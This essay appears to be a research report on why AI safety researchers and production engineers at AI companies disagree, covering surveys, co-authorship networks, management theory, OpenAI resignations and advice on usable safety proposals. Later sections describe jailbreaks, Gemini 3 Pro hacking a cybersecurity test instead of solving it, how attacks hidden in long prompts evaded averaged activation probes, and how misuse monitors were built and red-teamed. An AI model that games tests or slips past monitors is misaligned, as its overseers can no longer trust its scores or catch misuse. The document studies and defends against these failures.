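These terms may not matter much at work either. An engineer can judge a dataset of honest test reports without having heard of coherent extrapolated volition. Misunderstandings are more likely over ordinary words that the two groups use differently, such as "regression". Field's method would miss these misunderstandings, because an engineer and a statistician would both say they know the word well.

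Respondents who knew the safety terms tended to worry more. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, and even a few safety researchers among the respondents, who know the terms and worry about the risks, could produce part of the pattern. Some of the correlations were also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief.

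In a small experiment within Field's survey, each respondent read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to show that any of the texts had an effect. Reading one short text is a weak test of what a longer education in the subject would do, and only 87 of the 111 respondents continued past this stage.

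The groups differed more in some beliefs than in their knowledge of machine learning. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
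| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

People in industry rejected the last statement slightly more firmly than the safety researchers did. The difference means little with about 14 people in one group and seven in the other, but nothing in the answers suggests that people in industry look down on safety work. The two groups disagree instead about how serious the catastrophic risks are.

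The answers may also be out of date, because Field published them in February 2025 and far more capable models have appeared since. Shah said that Google DeepMind used to survey its researchers about safety and ask what had changed their minds. With perhaps one exception, they named an improvement in what models could do, such as the release of GPT-4. If industry respondents react the same way, they might be more worried now than when Field asked them.

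A pilot study looked at how safety researchers explain themselves to other specialists. Vael Gates and Collin Burns described it in *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, published in December 2022. Between 28 and 30 randomly selected authors from three machine-learning conferences in 2021 rated each of eight introductions to AI safety from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was.

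Participants gave their highest ratings to a series of essays by Jacob Steinhardt on how AI systems change as they grow, and their lowest to a talk by Joe Carlsmith about the danger that AI systems will seek power. They generally preferred technical texts by machine-learning researchers to philosophical ones. In written comments, they asked for empirical evidence and complained about speculation and appeals to fear. Gates added that the less popular texts were well liked among effective altruists, whose movement has produced many AI safety researchers. A text that convinces people in the field may therefore be a poor choice for outsiders.

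One reader of the study objected that liking a text is different from being persuaded by it. Steinhardt's essays spend little time on the risks of AI, so respondents may have rated them highly because there was less to disagree with. An article on an unrelated subject could have ranked first for the same reason. The ranking also depended on which texts were included. Stuart Russell's essay *Of Myths and Moonshine* came fifth of eight in this study, but Field's respondents liked an excerpt from it best of four texts.

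The study is now mainly of historical interest. It appeared within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and some dangers that seemed speculative to its participants are now routinely tested for. Its participants had written research papers, so it can't show what production engineers thought, even at the time.

### Counting contacts between groups

Two people can differ in all these ways and still work together every day, so how much contact the groups have is a separate question. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measures contact between AI safety authors and AI ethics authors, where ethics covers fairness, accountability and the present harms of AI. Its figures don't measure how far safety researchers are from production engineers, but its method could be adapted to do so.

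Roytburg and Miller started with about 102,000 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keyword lists and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers about safety or ethics. They labeled papers that matched only safety keywords "pure safety", papers that matched only ethics keywords "pure ethics", and the rest "mixed". They classified authors by their papers in the same way, then looked at which of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection had written papers together.

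A reported 83.1 per cent of co-authorship ties linked authors of the same kind. This figure appears to cover only ties between pure authors, because it exactly matches the separate percentages for safety and ethics when mixed authors are left out. There were 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors. If they had chosen co-authors from among themselves at random, about half of their ties would have been within their own group, so specialists do tend to work with their own kind. But 51 per cent of the 4,564 authors were mixed, so the field as a whole is less divided than the 83.1 per cent suggests.

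Roytburg and Miller also counted the co-author links separating safety authors from ethics authors. They could connect 16.9 per cent of these pairs within five links, compared with 21.5 per cent when they kept the network as it was and shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random. The two groups are therefore somewhat harder to connect than chance would predict.

They also found that the 1 per cent of authors with the most ties lay on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the two groups. With shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of the concentration comes from a few authors having a great many co-authors, whatever they write about. Without that comparison, the 58 per cent would seem to show that a few people connect the two fields.

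A common way to summarise contacts in a single number is the EI index, short for external and internal:

EI = (outside ties − inside ties) / all ties.

The index runs from −1, when all of a person's ties are inside their own group, to 1, when all are outside it. For the pure authors in Roytburg and Miller's study, 83.1 per cent of ties were inside the group and 16.9 per cent outside, giving an index of −0.66. If ties had formed at random, the index would have been about 0.

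The random value is close to 0 only because those two groups are similar in size. Suppose that 20 safety researchers work among 200 engineers, and that each researcher has 10 contacts, 6 of them engineers. The index is

(6 − 4) / 10 = 0.2.

A positive number makes the researchers look outward-facing. But each of them has 219 colleagues, of whom 200 are engineers and 19 are researchers. If they chose contacts at random, the expected index would be

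(200 − 19) / 219 ≈ 0.83.

If contacts formed at random, about nine of each researcher's ten contacts would be engineers, instead of six. The researchers therefore associate with each other far more than their positive index suggests. The same correction for group size separates baseline homophily from the rest.

The same contacts give a very different index for the engineers. Twenty researchers with six engineer contacts each make 120 ties between the groups, or 0.6 for each engineer. If engineers also have 10 contacts each, their average index is −0.88, close to the −0.82 that random choice would give. A manager who saw only the raw index might think the engineers were extremely inward-facing and tell them to make more contacts outside their group. At least 80 of the 200 engineers would have no contact with a safety researcher, because 120 ties can reach at most 120 engineers.

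Co-authorship would be a poor source for such a count inside an AI company, because many production engineers rarely publish. Records of who reviews whose code, or who attends the same meetings, would cover more of them, but would miss conversations over lunch and include meetings where the two groups never spoke to each other.

### Surveys inside one company

No published survey appears to compare safety researchers with production engineers inside one company. The internal survey that Shah mentioned covered views on safety at Google DeepMind, but he gave no figures and did not compare the two groups.

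Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* of its staff comes closer in form. Anthropic asked people which team they were on and whether their role was all research, mostly research, an even split, mostly engineering or all engineering. With those answers, the company could compare safety staff with people who do production work, and separate the effect of team from the effect of role. But the questions were about the use of AI tools, so the comparison would show who uses Claude and for what, without showing what either group thinks of the other's work.

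The five options also capture the overlap between the groups better than two would, and Bhowmik's measure of heterophily could be used with them. If the options were numbered from 1 to 5, a person who does mostly research and a person who does only engineering would be three points apart.

A survey designed to compare the two groups could ask members of both what production systems they have worked on, what they think their next promotion depends on, and whom they went to for advice in the past month. It could also ask them to explain a dozen everyday terms in their own words instead of rating how well they know them. Ratings would miss the difference if an engineer and a researcher both said they knew "regression" well but meant different things by it.

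## Do the two groups misunderstand each other, or do they want different things?

An engineer may understand a safety proposal and still turn it down because he thinks the benefit is too small, or because his manager will judge him on meeting a launch date. If most refusals are of this kind, research on likeness and difference has little to offer AI companies, because a better explanation won't make the engineer want the proposal. Diffusion researchers can easily miss this if they assume that an innovation is good and everyone should adopt it, since every refusal then looks like a failure of communication. Rogers criticised his own field for this assumption, which he called a "pro-innovation bias".

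The invented dataset of 20,000 honest test reports shows how the two kinds of refusal differ. Suppose each person weighs the benefit of the data, *B*, against the loss if it damages the coding scores, *L*, and let *p* be the probability of damage. It makes sense to accept the data when *B* is greater than *p* × *L*, or

*p* < *B* / *L*.

Suppose the researcher rates the benefit at 10 and the loss at 15, so she would accept any risk below 67 per cent. The engineer rates the benefit at 4 and the loss at 20, so his limit is 20 per cent. She first estimates the risk at 20 per cent, and he estimates it at 60. After a trial run, both estimate it at 40 per cent, but they still disagree about whether to accept it, because 40 per cent is below her limit and above his.

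If the trial had put the risk at 10 per cent, both would have accepted the data, and at 80 per cent both would have refused it. Their different priorities lead to different decisions only when the risk is between 20 and 67 per cent. Evidence can therefore settle some disputes even if the two sides' priorities never converge.

### Terms, meanings and interests

For *A Pragmatic View of Knowledge and Boundaries* (2002), the management scholar Paul Carlile observed four departments that depended on one another to create and make a high-volume product. He described their knowledge as localised around the problems of each job, embedded in people's methods, and invested, meaning that people had put effort into it that they didn't want to waste. An engineer who has spent a year balancing a training mix has something to lose when a colleague proposes to change it, even if both want a safe model.

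*Transferring, Translating, and Transforming* (Carlile, 2004) distinguishes three kinds of boundary between such groups, each calling for a different process. The table applies them to the invented dataset.

| Boundary | What the two people lack | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | A common language | He says "regression" and she thinks of fitting a line to data | Transfer: agree on terms, then pass the information across |
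| Semantic | A common meaning | Both ask whether the data "works"; she means fewer false reports, he means no drop in any score | Translation: find out what each person takes the word to cover |
| Pragmatic | Common interests | Both know the data will lower the coding score, and only he has to answer for that score | Transformation: negotiate the trade-off and change methods, targets or who decides |

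The boundaries are cumulative, so two people who want different things still need shared terms and meanings before they can bargain. According to *The Dynamics of Firm Knowledge and Competitive Advantage* (Carlile, 2004), the trouble starts when people treat a pragmatic boundary as a syntactic one, responding to a conflict of interests as if it were a lack of shared terms and sending more information. A safety researcher does this if she answers a refusal over launch dates with another paper about honesty.

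Carlile's example is the passenger jet engine market. In the early 1990s General Electric (GE) began to sell engines at cost and earn its money from servicing them, so it needed engines that were easy to service. The company let maintenance staff talk to design engineers and, in some cases, press for changes to the design. It also had to change career paths and the sources of power and status inside the firm. Its rival Pratt and Whitney bought service companies but left its products and organisation largely unchanged. Pratt and Whitney made money servicing GE's engines but mostly lost money servicing its own.

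GE's maintenance staff presumably already knew which parts were hard to reach, but they gained influence once the company earned its profit from their work. A safety team might likewise gain more if its company set a launch target for false test reports than if it held a series of talks about why they matter. But Carlile offers the case as an illustration. He compares two firms after one had already won, and GE's success may have had other causes.

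The scheme classifies disputes but doesn't predict which kind will occur, and real disputes often fit more than one row. Carlile does expect new conditions to make boundaries harder to cross, because the agreed terms no longer cover what matters. AI companies may be especially prone to this. If a team agreed on what counted as a "harmful reply" when its model could only write text, it has to settle the question again once the model can send emails and run code.

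### Misunderstandings in manufacturing firms

Deborah Dougherty studied semantic boundaries in *Interpretive Barriers to Successful Product Innovation in Large Firms* (1992). She interviewed 80 people from different departments who had worked on 18 new products at five large firms. She concluded that departments form separate "thought worlds", each with its own knowledge and sense of what matters. Everyone might agree that a product had to suit the market, but technical staff thought about what the product could do, while sales staff thought about the particular customers they had to satisfy that season.

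The firms' routines made this worse, because they let each department finish its part without learning why the others saw the product differently. The teams that succeeded tended to break the routines and develop a shared understanding of the customer. Dougherty relied on people's recollections, and members of a successful team may remember more cooperation than there was. Still, her finding suggests that a safety researcher and an engineer can both sincerely say they want a "reliable" model but have different products in mind.

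For *Sharing Meaning Across Occupational Communities* (2003), Beth Bechky spent about a year at a company that made equipment for semiconductor factories, where she watched misunderstandings as they happened. Engineers designed the machines on paper, technicians built prototypes and assemblers put together the machines for sale. Bechky traced their misunderstandings to differences in the groups' language, where they worked and how they thought of the product. Engineers thought of a machine through its drawings, while assemblers knew it as an object with parts that did or didn't fit.

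Further explanation often didn't help. People made more progress when someone pointed to the machine or fetched the part in question, which both sides could understand from their own work. For the invented dataset, the equivalent might be a transcript in which the engineer's own model wrote that it had run a test, next to the log showing that it ran none. He could check both without knowing anything about alignment research.

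Even at this company, the groups had conflicting interests. Bechky's second article from the same fieldwork, *Object Lessons* (2003), describes how they used drawings and machines to defend their control over parts of the work. Engineers had authority over the drawings, so an assembler who understood a fault might still not be allowed to correct it. Her two articles show that even when people plainly misunderstand each other, their dispute may not be about meaning.

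### What jailbreaks meant to people outside Google DeepMind

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it would normally refuse. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shah recalled that outside researchers had published a lot of work on jailbreaks a year or two earlier. Some argued that models were so easy to jailbreak that the companies must be bad at aligning them, and some thought that no defence was possible. Shah said that Google DeepMind hadn't tried to stop jailbreaks. It didn't think its models were capable enough for misuse to be a particular worry. By safety it meant protecting users from harmful model behaviour that nobody intended, and a person who jailbreaks a model intends the result.

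This is a clear semantic boundary, since both sides saw the same models give the same answers but interpreted them differently. The outsiders took the answers as a failed attempt at alignment, while Google DeepMind's staff saw them as something the company had not tried to prevent. A short conversation could have corrected the outsiders' inference, though it might also have left them with a better complaint and a disagreement about priorities. They could have replied that the company should have been trying to prevent such answers, since a good defence takes time to develop and the next model might be more dangerous.

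By the time of the interview, Google DeepMind had started trying to stop jailbreaks, and Shah said it would definitely use research on how to defend against them. He attributed the change to models becoming capable enough for misuse to be a serious problem, not to researchers explaining themselves better. But this is one insider's memory of a public debate, and Shah said he didn't know how other companies had seen it.

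A second disagreement in the interview concerned the safety report for Gemini 3 Pro. Wiblin put the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's objections to Shah, including that the company had found it reassuring when the model hacked a cybersecurity test instead of solving it. Shah answered that the model had found an easier route that the testers hadn't intended, and that they had counted this as a success in its score of 11 out of 12. A high score on that test is a reason for more concern, so the company had done what Mowshowitz wanted. Explaining how the test was scored resolved much of the disagreement.

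Explanation did less to settle the wider argument about what such reports are for. Critics want enough detail to hold a company to account, while Shah sees the report mainly as a formal record that the company has judged the model safe. He understood why critics asked for more, but said he would refuse any request whose only purpose was to show commitment to the safety community by making a sacrifice, because it would take resources from work that makes models safer. Shah is a safety researcher, so production engineers are not the only people who can understand such a request and still refuse it.

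### Who gets the chips?

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company pledged to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far to this work over the next four years. Both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported Leike's charge that products had come before safety culture. Leike also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Later that month Jeremy Kahn, citing about half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team, reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team's share of computing power never came close to 20 per cent.

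Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. In a longer post, he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, defended its record and wrote that it would be acceptable if safety standards delayed releases. Neither post addressed the 20 per cent pledge. By then, OpenAI had dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. According to *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024), the company then set up a Safety and Security Committee, with Altman as a member, and gave it 90 days to evaluate the company's safety processes.

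Some of this dispute may have been about meaning, because "20 per cent of the computing power secured to date" can be read in several ways. If a company can do 100 units of computing a year when it makes such a pledge, and its capacity doubles every year, it will do 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 units over four years. The table shows what the safety team would get.

| Reading of the pledge | Units over four years | Share of all computing |
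|---|---|---|
| A fifth of everything the company has in each year | 300 | 20% |
| A fifth of the original capacity, every year | 80 | 5.3% |
| A fifth of one year at the original capacity, spread over four years | 20 | 1.3% |

The largest amount is 15 times the smallest, although the real capacities would give different figures. A clearer sentence in 2023 would have shown both sides how far apart they were, but they would still have had to divide the same number of chips between training the next product and running safety experiments.

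Differences in background explain little here. Leike was a senior machine-learning researcher who had co-led one of the company's main research teams, and OpenAI's leaders very likely understood what he was asking for. He said he had long disagreed with them about the company's core priorities. If that is accurate, the boundary was pragmatic, and a liaison who explained the team's needs more clearly would not have helped much. The accounts of refused requests come from one side, though. The leaders may have thought that the extra experiments would teach them little, or that other safety work needed the chips more, and those would be disagreements about evidence as well as interests.

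### Is the culture at fault?

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework (its rules for handling severe risks) and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He resigned in autumn 2026 and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he objected to "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems appear. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one human error can't cause a disaster.

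One of Robinson's complaints is that his colleagues at OpenAI were too alike. In an extract that Zvi Mowshowitz published, Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* also quotes his view that the moment called for humility, which doesn't come naturally to people who have succeeded through extreme confidence. If he is right, safety researchers and production engineers at OpenAI may share an optimism that both should question. Closer contact between them would not correct it, and the company would need people who differ from both groups.

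Robinson also complains about speed. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he felt he should have stayed and fought for change, but found it nearly impossible because the company was moving so fast. A culture of speed can produce both misunderstandings and conflicts of interest, so blaming the culture doesn't show which matters more. People who rush from one launch to the next have little time to explain things to each other, and anyone whose success depends on the next launch has a reason to resist delaying it.

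OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, went further in a reply quoted by Mowshowitz, calling the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct" and agreeing that AI had not adopted enough safety engineering from other fields. At least one person inside the company therefore understood the critique well and agreed with much of it, which makes it hard to attribute the whole problem to misunderstanding.

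The argument over "iterative deployment" began partly as confusion about what the term meant. Miles Brundage, who formerly led OpenAI's work on readiness for AGI, regretted having helped to spread the idea. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon called it a huge success because it let people learn whether AI had become too dangerous to scale much further. Brundage replied that people used the term to mean many different things. He objected to releasing systems with flaws the company already knew about, but not to getting some experience of a system in real use. His distinction left a smaller but harder question of how serious a known flaw must be before it should stop a launch.

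Robinson also raises a problem that Carlile's scheme leaves out. He told the journalist Ezra Klein that alignment is a science problem, not an engineering one, and that the obstacle isn't a lack of resources or effort but that "we don't know how". If nobody knows how to make a very capable model safe, neither translation between the groups nor shared goals will supply a method. Negotiation could at most decide whether the company waits until researchers find one.

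### Apathetic or adversarial?

Shah disagrees with people who treat AI companies as opponents, and he thinks it unhealthy for safety staff to see their own company that way. When an audience member asked whether his team could veto the training or release of a model, he said its role is advisory. If he sees a problem, he tells his manager, Anca Dragan, who can pass on a recommendation not to launch, but Google's chief executive can overrule it. Shah described his job as giving decision makers the right information.

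He advised outsiders to think of a company as apathetic. He added that this is a simplification, because he thinks Google DeepMind does care about safety. But any change to a shipped model can interfere with many other requirements, and everyone is busy, so the company can make only a few safety changes at a time. Someone who wants a change should spell out exactly what to do and why it won't harm anything else.

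In the earlier formula, an apathetic company puts a small positive value on the benefit and a high value on the possible loss. It will accept a useful change if the risk and work involved are close to zero. A truly adversarial company would refuse the change even if it involved no risk or work, because it would see the change itself as a loss. A researcher can therefore win over an apathetic company by doing more of the preparation herself, but would waste her time doing so with an adversarial one.

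As evidence that Google DeepMind cares, Shah cited its long-standing funding of a safety team it didn't need to have. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI also set up a safety team and promised it a lot of computing power. His account of testing is stronger evidence. He said that before any launch, the company tests the model for present-day harms, such as helping to write a suicide note, and won't release it if the results are bad enough. He gave no example of a launch that these tests had stopped.

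Many people who left OpenAI describe a harsher place. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained, and that the others had left by "individually giving up". He also called the company reckless (TheWrap, *AI Employees Should Have a ‘Right To Warn’ About Looming Trouble*). Kokotajlo reportedly gave up shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth rather than sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. That is a good reason to think he is sincere, though he could still be wrong about the company's motives.

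Departures are weak evidence of conflict because people leave for different reasons. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) covers resignations from three companies in a single week and notes that the reasons varied. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic that week, wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, but Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he didn't specify why he was leaving. The most dissatisfied people are the most likely to resign and to speak out. Shah's position has the opposite drawback because he still works for the company he describes, though he stressed that his opinions were his own.

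Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025 after a year, gave a different account of the company. He said there was no personal drama behind his departure. According to Inc. Russia, he had helped launch Codex, a coding agent that about eight engineers, four researchers and a few designers and managers built in seven weeks. He thought OpenAI focused on practical risks, such as disinformation and biological weapons, as well as theoretical dangers from superintelligence. He and Kokotajlo could both be describing OpenAI accurately if French-Owen was thinking of present misuse and Kokotajlo of a future system that escapes control.

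Shah and the departing staff were also mostly talking about different decisions. Shah was explaining how to get a particular change into a model, while Leike and Robinson were complaining about how a company divides its computing power and how fast it releases products. A company can care very much about a launch date without caring about a dataset. Shah's advice seems the better starting point for a single dataset or test, because preparing a good proposal takes little effort and the researcher will learn from the response whether Shah is right. A conflict of interest is more plausible from the start when the decision is about chips or launch dates. This judgement relies on a few people's accounts of two companies, and relations at other companies may be quite different.

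### Signs that tell the two problems apart

A simple check is to have the engineer explain the proposal and the reasons for it until the researcher agrees that he has it right. She then does the same for his objection. If either of them fails, they still have a misunderstanding to clear up, even if they also disagree about other things. If both succeed and the engineer still refuses the proposal, more explanation is unlikely to help.

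Before she runs a test, the researcher can also ask the engineer what result would change his mind. An engineer who mainly doubts the facts should be able to name one, for instance a drop of less than half a point in the coding score. If she meets that condition and he sets a new one, he may have had another reason all along, or he may have learned something from the test. Shah said of his own company's evaluations that better knowledge of a risk is hard to distinguish from moving the goalposts. Writing down the reason for each new condition would help an outsider judge which had happened.

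Another sign is how an engineer responds when a change no longer has a downside for him. Suppose the safety team offers to supply the chips for the trial run, and a manager agrees not to hold him responsible for a small drop in the coding score. If he then accepts the data, he already understood the proposal well enough and had refused because of what he stood to lose. If he still refuses, he may not have understood the benefit, or he may oppose the change itself.

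A company could test for heterophily by varying who presents its safety proposals. A former production engineer could present a random half of them, with the same figures and costs, while the original researchers present the rest. If the engineer's half did clearly better, differences between the groups would be blocking work that the company was willing to use. If the two halves did equally badly, a liaison with a production engineering background would probably add little.

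A company could also use its existing records to check whether the timing of refusals points to misunderstanding or to something else. Misunderstandings should be about as common in a quiet month as in the week before a launch, if people have time to talk. If engineers accept a certain kind of change early in a project but refuse it near the deadline, the deadline is more likely the cause. Sometimes they will be right to refuse, because a late change leaves less time to find what it broke. The company could check whether this was the reason by seeing if the same proposals get into the next model, when there is time to test them.

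## What must a safety proposal contain for a production team to use it?

A change meant to make a model safer can break something unrelated to safety. Shah explained why in the 80,000 Hours interview. The people who build a model like Gemini have to produce a single set of weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and run it on a single serving system. That model has to follow instructions, behave safely, handle many languages and reply quickly. Shah guessed that there were about a hundred such requirements, all of which interact.

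Suppose a change has a 1 per cent chance of damaging each of 100 requirements, independently of the others. The chance that it damages none of them is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37 per cent. Testing for damage also produces false alarms. If each of 100 tests has a 5 per cent chance of showing a drop that isn't real, even a harmless change will produce about five false alarms, and an engineer has to investigate them all. These percentages are invented and real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows how a small dataset could create days of work for a production team.

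Wiblin asked whether this fragility makes it hard for a company to respond quickly to a new safety problem. Shah agreed that it does to some extent. The weights are the hardest part to change, so the company mostly responds with filters outside the model, which it can update more easily and aim at particular prompts. He added that filters can't solve every problem. For example, a filter can block a reply that contains dangerous instructions, but it can't teach a model to write more careful code.

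### What Shah looks for

Shah's advice is for outside researchers who want a company to use their work more or less immediately, but most of it would also help a safety researcher inside the company. He first recommends that researchers describe a project to someone at the company before putting much time into it, and ask whether the result would be useful. He thought this was probably the most effective step, and said that surprisingly many people skip it. The researcher in the invented example wrote 20,000 conversations before she learned that the engineer worried about latency. If she had asked him first, she could have written shorter ones.

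The company also has to care about the problem. Google DeepMind would have had little use for a jailbreak defence while it thought its models were too weak for misuse to matter. Opinion sometimes reverses. Shah recalled that two or three years earlier, people liked the idea of adding alignment research to the pre-training data so that models could help with it. He said the prevailing view is now closer to the opposite, partly because a misaligned model could learn from the data how to evade safeguards. Anyone who had spent those years collecting many alignment papers for training would now find little demand for them.

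Shah then wants either a solution or a way to measure the problem. His team is unlikely to use research that only explains a phenomenon, unless it concerns a core problem the team cares about a lot.

Researchers should test a solution on the measures the company cares about, as well as on the problem it is meant to solve. Shah named computing cost, latency and organisational complexity. A method that runs many extra steps after the model has written its reply, while the user waits, is probably a nonstarter. His example of organisational complexity was a method that changes the scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools), reads the model's internal state, and connects the two. Several teams would have to agree to it and do the work. If four teams each independently have a 70 per cent chance of agreeing, all four will agree only about a quarter of the time.

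He advises trying hard to make the simplest method work before trying anything fancier. This goes against academic incentives, but it makes particular sense for a shipped model. A simple method has fewer parts that can interfere with other requirements, and engineers who didn't invent it can repair it.

Datasets, metrics, evaluations and monitors do well on these tests. A post-training team already mixes data from many sources, so it can add a new dataset without building new infrastructure. An evaluation doesn't change the model, and a monitor can run alongside the model and alert a team. Datasets are the riskiest of these because training on them changes the model's weights. Shah would find a proposal fairly compelling if the dataset clearly improved one measure and didn't appear to harm the three others it was most likely to harm. So he expects the researcher to check only the obvious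 risks and leaves the rest to the company's own tests.

### Can both groups use the same evaluation?

The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer introduced the term "boundary object" in 1989 for things that let groups work together without agreeing about everything. A boundary object is flexible enough for each group to use in its own way, but stable enough that they all recognise it as the same thing. Star and Griesemer studied a zoology museum in Berkeley, California, in the early twentieth century. Its director was researching evolution and habitat, and needed specimens with exact records of where and when they were caught. Many of the amateur collectors who supplied him cared more about preserving California's wildlife, and trappers wanted payment. Standard forms let them all contribute without learning the director's theories.

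The researcher and the engineer could use the same evaluation for different purposes. Suppose she writes 1,000 coding tasks that give the model a chance to claim it ran a test when it didn't, and a program checks each reply against the log. She can use the results to study how training produces dishonest reports. The engineer can add the tasks to the checks he runs on every version and see whether the rate of false reports rises. This works even if he doesn't believe that false reports are an early sign of something worse and she doesn't care about his launch date.

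A shared evaluation would fail as a boundary object if only the researcher could run it, or if she and the engineer read the score in opposite ways. Mowshowitz's misreading of the cybersecurity result in the Gemini 3 Pro safety report shows how easily the second can happen. A shared evaluation also doesn't settle how much the result matters. While they only monitor the rate, each can interpret it privately. Once a launch depends on it, they have to agree on a limit, which means negotiating over their interests again.

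### Two monitors built for production

In January 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each published a paper on monitors that detect attempts to misuse a model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) covers requests for help with cyberattacks, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

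The obvious monitor is a second language model that reads every request, but it can double the cost if it is as capable as the first. Both papers use a cheaper device called an activation probe. As a model reads or writes each token (a word or part of one), it computes thousands of internal numbers, its activations. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results:

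score = *w* · *x* + *b*,

where *x* is the list of activations, *w* the list of learned weights and *b* a constant. A high score means that the text is probably harmful.

The main model has already computed *x*, so the only extra computation is this sum. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all 46 layers of a mid-sized open model would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

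Probes worked well on short prompts but failed on very long ones, which customers also send. The simplest probe averages its scores over the whole prompt. If a 900,000-token prompt contains a harmful request of 1,000 tokens scoring 5 each, and the rest is harmless code scoring −1 per token, the average is −0.99 and the probe misses the request. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, this kind of probe missed 99 per cent of attacks in long prompts. They solved the problem by averaging over windows of ten tokens and taking the highest average, and the probe they selected missed only 3 per cent. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but raised the cost of training 22-fold.

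Their overall measure combines missed attacks with false alarms, and penalises a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This weighting makes sense when attacks are rare. If one request in 100,000 is an attack, a monitor that catches 90 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 0.7 per cent of everything else would catch 90 attacks and raise about 70,000 false alarms in 10 million requests.

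On this measure, the selected probe had an error of 2.64 per cent, compared with 2.04 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro when used as monitors. The uncertainties are wide, so the three are comparable, but the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. When the probe classified the clear cases and Flash classified the uncertain ones, the error was lower than Flash's alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

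The weights in such a measure can determine which monitor ranks higher. Pro raised fewer false alarms than Flash on all four sets of harmless requests, but missed more attacks on all five sets of harmful ones. Flash came out slightly ahead overall, but a heavy enough penalty for false alarms would reverse the order. Researchers and engineers can both use this evaluation only after someone has decided how to weigh false alarms against missed attacks.

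Kramár and colleagues also followed the advice about simple methods. They first generated disguised attacks for testing with a system that improved each one over several attempts, then dropped the system because a single attempt worked about as well. They trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points, including the older kinds they hoped to beat. Even so, in a side test on public datasets, their basic linear probe scored 0.81 out of 1, while a similar classifier from earlier research scored 0.94. They attributed the gap to training settings chosen for larger probes and used the earlier classifier for comparison. The linear probes in the cyberattack tests may also have been poorly tuned, but that would not explain why averaging fails on long prompts.

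Anthropic's first monitor worked but increased computing too much. The increase was 23.7 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*. The table tracks Cunningham and colleagues' work from an updated version of that system to their final one. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real requests refused |
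|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, which judges prompts and replies separately | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier screens, larger one checks what it flags | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe screens, probe and classifier together check what it flags | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

A researcher who measured only security could have stopped at the version in the second row, which had half as many vulnerabilities but used 50 per cent more computing. The next two versions reduced the computing needed. In the last one, the probe passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the larger classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at roughly 1 per cent for one of the company's models.

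The evidence for lower cost is stronger than the evidence for better security. Testers found one serious vulnerability in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. At the earlier system's rate, they would have found about four on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none.

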